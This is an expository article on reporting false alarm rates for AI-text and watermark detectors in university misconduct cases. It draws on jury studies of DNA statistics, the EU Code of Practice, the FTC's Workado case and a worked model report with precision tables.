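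Some items on Melbourne's list do not add independent evidence. A teacher who finds the language unusual for the course may be reacting to the same smooth style that set off the detector. Invented references and odd metadata are more useful because they have different causes. Asking the student to explain the essay is also more useful for this reason, though nerves or weak spoken English can make an honest student do badly.

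A sound policy also depends on staff and students understanding the score. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explains that the tool flags a sentence only if it scores at least 98%. It then tells students that if the tool marks 40% of a text as AI-generated, it is "98% confident that is the case". This again mistakes a score for a probability. Farrago, a student publication at the university, interviewed students, tutors and student advocates, whose accounts suggested that staff often fail to distinguish a flag from evidence.

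## Reporting a false alarm rate

People can draw different conclusions from the same error rate depending on how it is worded. In one of Koehler's experiments, some mock jurors (volunteers who decide an invented case) read that a suspect who was not the source of a blood sample would have a 0.1% chance of matching it. Others read that one in 1,000 people in Houston who were not the source would also match. According to Times Higher Education, 56% of jurors who got the first kind of wording thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source, compared with 10% of those who got the second kind. The second wording reminds readers that other people would match too.

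Anyone who reports a detector's flag has to make a similar choice. The best evidence on how to make it comes from experiments on DNA and other forensic evidence. None of those experiments involved an AI detector.

### Stating the error rate beside the match probability

In 1995 Koehler, Chia and Lindsey tested how mock jurors respond to information about laboratory error in a case where the random match probability was one in a billion. Some jurors heard only that number, while others heard a laboratory error rate of 2% or 0.1%, or a rate that combined the two risks. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) reports that jurors who heard only the match probability convicted twice as often as the others. An error rate of 2% cuts the likelihood ratio from a billion to 50, so the others had good reason to be more cautious.

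Nance and Morris (2005), in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, found nearly the opposite in a large study of people from an Illinois jury pool. The match probability was 1 in 40,000, and some groups also heard that the laboratory had a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. That error rate should have made the evidence about 41 times weaker. Where it had any effect, it made participants more willing to convict.

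| Experiment | Coincidental match | Laboratory error | Likelihood ratio without and with error | Effect of stating the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koehler, Chia and Lindsey | 1 in a billion | 2% or 0.1% | 1 billion; 50 or 1,000 | Half as many convictions |
| Nance and Morris | 1 in 40,000 | 0.1% | 40,000; 976 | None, or more willingness to convict |

*Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence* (1999) offers one possible explanation. Schklar and Diamond gave 219 psychology students a two-page account of a sexual assault trial with one of seven versions of the expert's testimony. In some versions the chance of a coincidental match was 2% and the chance of a laboratory error was one in a billion, and in others the numbers were swapped. The likelihood ratio is about 50 either way. The students combined the two numbers incorrectly, and their existing beliefs about laboratory errors and tampering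 also affected how much weight they gave the match.

A juror who already assumes that laboratories make a false match in 1 in 100 comparisons should find the evidence stronger after hearing that the rate is 1 in 1,000. This may have happened in Illinois, but it cannot fully explain why the two results differ, because some of the jurors in 1995 also heard a rate of 1 in 1,000.

Most of these experiments found that jurors gave the match less weight than Bayes' rule requires. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, describe an exception, an earlier study in which jurors gave DNA evidence too much weight when the match probability was one in a trillion and the chance of a laboratory error was high. A watermark flag could mislead people in the same way if its nominal false alarm rate is tiny and its process error rate is much larger. A report should therefore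 state the process error rate, or say that nobody has measured it, because readers will otherwise guess.

### Counts instead of probabilities

In *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003) gave 127 advanced law students and 27 legal professionals in Germany two realistic rape case files. In one file the expert stated the numbers as probabilities, and in the other as counts.

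| | Probability version | Count version |
|---|---|---|
| Men who fit the description | 10 million | 10 million |
| Men with the DNA profile | 0.0001% chance for each | About 10 |
| Men without the profile whom the test would report as matching | 0.001% chance for each | About 100 |

The participants had to work out how likely a man with a reported match was to have the profile, and how likely he was to be the source. The test would report a match for about 110 men, of whom ten have the profile and one is the source, so the answers are 9% and 0.9%.

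Only one student and a few professionals could work this out from the probabilities. With the counts, about 40% to 50% of the students and 70% to 75% of the professionals got it right. At least half of the answers given with probabilities came from subtracting the profile's frequency from 100%, which gives 99.9999%. Paying participants for correct answers made no difference. In every condition, guilty verdicts were 50% to 100% more common with probabilities than with counts.

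Kaye, who edited the journal, pointed out in a preface that the count version gave readers the expected numbers of true and false matches, so they only had to divide. Changing only the notation, from 0.0001% to "1 in a million", might not help. The correct answer of 0.9% assumes that all 10 million men are equally likely to be the source. In one of the two files, the victim had identified the defendant, so the true probability in that case was higher than 0.9%, and an acquittal was not necessarily the better verdict.

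Counts can also make evidence look weaker than it is. Kaye and his co-authors showed a 70-minute filmed robbery trial to 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware, and had them deliberate in 60 juries of eight. The trial's DNA evidence was mitochondrial, which is much less distinctive than DNA from the cell nucleus. The prosecution's expert said that the test would exclude 99.98% of white men, which left six in the local area. The defence expert argued that near matches should count too, which raised the number to 57. The percentage excluded fell only from 99.98% to 99.80%.

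Most jurors accepted the defence expert's criticism. Many also tended to agree with the defence lawyer that a match shared by dozens of local men was worthless, which is the defence attorney's fallacy. Fewer committed the prosecutor's fallacy. The trial encouraged this difference, because the researchers had the defence lawyer argue for the first fallacy and kept the prosecutor from suggesting the second. The study still has advantages over most earlier ones, which used short written summaries and no group deliberation.

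### Five ways to report the same flag

Suppose a detector flags 1 in 10,000 human-written essays and 80% of AI-written ones, and process errors cause wrongful reports for another 1 in 1,000 human-written essays. A university could report a flag from this detector in any of the following forms.

| Form | What the report would state |
|---|---|
| Single rate | The detector flags 1 in 10,000 human-written essays |
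| Separate rates | 1 in 10,000 through the detector's own false alarms, and 1 in 1,000 through process errors |
| Likelihood ratio | A reported flag is 727 times as probable if AI wrote the essay as if a person did |
| Verbal scale | The flag gives moderately strong support for AI authorship |
| Precision | 42%, 88% or 99% of reported flags are right if AI wrote 0.1%, 1% or 10% of essays |

The single rate is short and easy to check, but it leaves out the more common cause of wrongful reports. A combined rate of about 1.1 in 1,000 includes that cause and saves readers a calculation that students in Schklar and Diamond's study got wrong. Separate rates, which the Research Council's 1992 committee preferred, show how many wrongful reports a repeat check might catch. A report can give both separate rates and their total.

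Bayes' rule uses the likelihood ratio, which depends partly on the detection rate. In *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, Koehler (1996) argues that the ratio should include laboratory error, because the evidence is a reported match, which could be wrong. But he doubted that jurors would understand the ratio, and he tested three wordings on 256 adults at the University of Texas. The invented case included a DNA match and a victim who was "pretty sure" of her identification.

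| What the expert said about a match with a frequency of 1 in 100 | Average estimate that the defendant was the source | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 person in 100 would have this profile | 65% | 21% |
| The match is 100 times more likely if the defendant is the source than if he is not | 75% | 35% |
| Given the match, the defendant is 100 times more likely to be the source than not | 80% | 41% |

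The second wording gives a likelihood ratio, and the third gives posterior odds, which an expert cannot know from the DNA alone. The groups given these two wordings were both more convinced than the first group, and the difference between them could easily have been chance, so many people probably read a likelihood ratio as posterior odds. Changing the frequency from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 had no detectable effect on either measure.

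Experts make the same mistake. In a 1996 Texas case, a paternity test gave a likelihood ratio of 14,961, and the director of a DNA laboratory testified that the defendant was 14,961 times more likely to be the father than a random man.

A likelihood ratio also depends on the claim being tested. Koehler gives the example of a juror in the O. J. Simpson trial who thought there was a 20% chance that police had planted the blood. For that juror, the ratio for the claim that Simpson had been at the scene could be at most 5, however rare the DNA profile was. Suppose a fifth of the students who follow the rules use a permitted AI translator that leaves a watermark. If the detector catches translated and AI-written essays equally often, a flag has a likelihood ratio of at most about 5 for the claim that a student broke the rules. A report should therefore state the exact claim before it gives a ratio.

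Verbal scales avoid numbers that people might misread. A British association of forensic laboratories recommends these phrases:

| Likelihood ratio | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Weak or limited support |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong support |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong support |

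The bands are so wide that flags with ratios of 120 and 727 both give "moderately strong support". If AI wrote 1% of essays, the first flag is 55% likely to be right and the second 88%.

Thompson and Newman compared this scale with match probabilities and likelihood ratios in an online experiment with 541 American adults. The evidence was either DNA or a shoeprint, and its strength corresponded to a likelihood ratio of either 100 or a million. For shoeprints, the stronger evidence changed verdicts only when the expert gave a match probability. People who read "very strong support" or a ratio of a million reacted much like those who read "moderate support" or a ratio of 100.

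The type of evidence also affected verdicts. When the statistics were the same, 24.1% of participants convicted on DNA evidence and 9.9% on a shoeprint. *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020) likewise found fewer guilty decisions for voice comparison than for fingerprints. A teacher's general opinion of AI detectors may therefore influence a decision as much as the stated false alarm rate does.

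Precision comes closest to what a teacher wants to know and is easy to express in counts, but it depends on a base rate that may be unknown. A table showing precision at several base rates makes this dependence clear, but it also lets readers pick the row that suits them. None of the experiments above tested such a table. The results of Lindsey and colleagues support presenting each row as counts of correct and false flags, and the Delaware study suggests adding a note that a flag may be useful evidence even when many flags are false alarms.

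### What European and American rules ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, has the most detailed rules on testing watermark detectors. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's marking requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August and to older ones since 2 December.

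Providers that sign the Code must measure how accurately they detect their own marks, using metrics such as an error rate. They must show low error rates on varied samples that include both their own marked content and other content. The other content may include text from other companies' AI systems, but the Code does not require it. This is a weakness, as the AI-designed watermark that flagged unmarked chatbot replies showed. As far as possible, providers must test on data that was not used to develop the system. They must also report results for content of different lengths and kinds.

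The Code gives no number for "low". A provider with a false alarm rate of 1% and another with a rate of one in a million could both claim to comply. The Code's glossary defines the error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated. That is a false alarm rate, whereas "error rate" would normally include misses too. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test against their own and may choose whether to involve outside experts. Authorities can request the compliance documentation, but the Code does not require providers to show an error rate to the person who reads a detection result.

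It does require results that ordinary people can understand and that show, where feasible, whether they come from metadata, a watermark or another technique. User studies to check that people understand the results are optional, but the experiments on jurors suggest that they should be required.

For plain text, the Code lets providers restrict watermark detection to verified experts, because the results may be misleading or have low confidence. Providers must lift the restriction once more reliable methods are established. Universities, journalists and fact-checkers can count as experts, so a university might have access to a detector that an accused student cannot use. Any user with access can request a signed copy of the result with a timestamp and a hash (a short code computed from the text). The hash lets the student confirm which text the university checked.

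The Code expresses more doubt about detectors that work without a mark, including those that judge text by its style. It states that, when it was published, these detectors were not mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. The Commission also planned separate guidelines before August on who must comply, which content the law covers and how providers can demonstrate compliance. The topics it announced did not include a numerical limit on error rates.

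In the United States, the FTC's case against Workado concerns a seller's claims rather than a testing procedure. Workado had advertised its detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) that customers were submitting marketing text to a model tuned for academic writing.

The notice describes the 53% found in testing as accuracy on non-academic, AI-generated text. If that wording is exact, 53% is a detection rate and does not measure false alarms. An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", but a coin toss would also flag half of all human-written texts. A detector that caught 53% of AI texts and falsely flagged 1% of human ones would have a likelihood ratio of 53. The FTC's case against the 98% claim does not depend on the false alarm rate, but anyone deciding whether to trust one of Workado's flags would need to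 know it.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) reports that the agency approved the final order on 28 August 2025. The order covers detectors of AI-made text, images and video. Workado must support any claim with evidence that is sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and must describe that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. It binds only Workado and does not require the company to publish a false alarm rate.

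### A model report for one flag

The following report uses invented numbers. A university has checked a student's essay for the watermarks of ten AI providers, and one detector has flagged it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The essay carries a watermark from one of the ten providers |
| Result | Provider A's detector reported a mark, with a p-value of 4 in a million. The other nine reported none |
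| Record | Signed result file with the essay's hash, the detector version and the date |
| Nominal false alarm rate | 1 in 100,000 for each key, if the keys are random, the detector discards repeated phrases, and the wording arose independently of the keys |
| Number of comparisons | Ten keys, all chosen beforehand. The nominal rate for the whole check is at most 1 in 10,000 |
| Empirical false alarm rate | No flags on 30,000 essays under the same ten keys. The 95% upper limit is 1 in 10,000 |
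| Population tested | English undergraduate essays of 800 to 2,000 words, written before the keys came into use |
| Process error | No wrongful reports in 300 blind submissions of human-written essays. The 95% upper limit for wrongful reports from any cause is 1% |
| Detection rate | 80%, from 1,000 unedited essays by the ten providers' models. Not measured for paraphrased text |
| What the flag does not show | Whether the AI wrote, translated or edited the essay, whether the student quoted marked text, who used the AI, and whether the rules allowed it |

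The last part of the report gives the precision. The middle column assumes that nobody mishandles the essay or misreads the result. The right-hand column uses the highest rate of wrongful reports consistent with the blind submissions.

| Share of essays that carry a mark | Precision with no process errors | Precision if 1% of unmarked essays lead to a wrongful report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 45% |
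| 10% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 99% |

For teachers with little time, the university could restate the most cautious row as counts at the top of the page: "If 100 of 10,000 essays carry a mark, this check reports about 80 of them, and possibly as many as 99 others." The sentence needs "possibly" because 1% is an upper limit, not an estimate.

Some entries will often be missing. A university using Anthropic's detector in early December 2026 would have had to write "not published" for the nominal rate. If it had made no blind submissions, it should also have written "not measured" under process error and left out the middle column, since readers might mistake its figures for the answer.

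A seller could describe the same ten-provider check as "99% accurate". This would be true of the detectors alone on a test set where one text in 20 carries a mark, because they would correctly classify 80% of the marked texts and nearly all of the others. Their accuracy would be 90% if half the texts were marked.

The same accuracy figure can also describe very different detectors. On an equal mix of AI and human texts, a detector that catches 98% of AI texts and never flags a human one is 99% accurate. So is a detector that catches every AI text but flags 2% of human ones. If AI wrote 1% of the essays that a university checks, all of the first detector's flags are correct, but only 34% of the second detector's are.

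The university can also use the full report to see which test would be most useful next. More work on the watermark would hardly change the right-hand column, but a test of 3,000 blind submissions that produced no wrongful reports would raise the precision in the first row from 45% to 89%.
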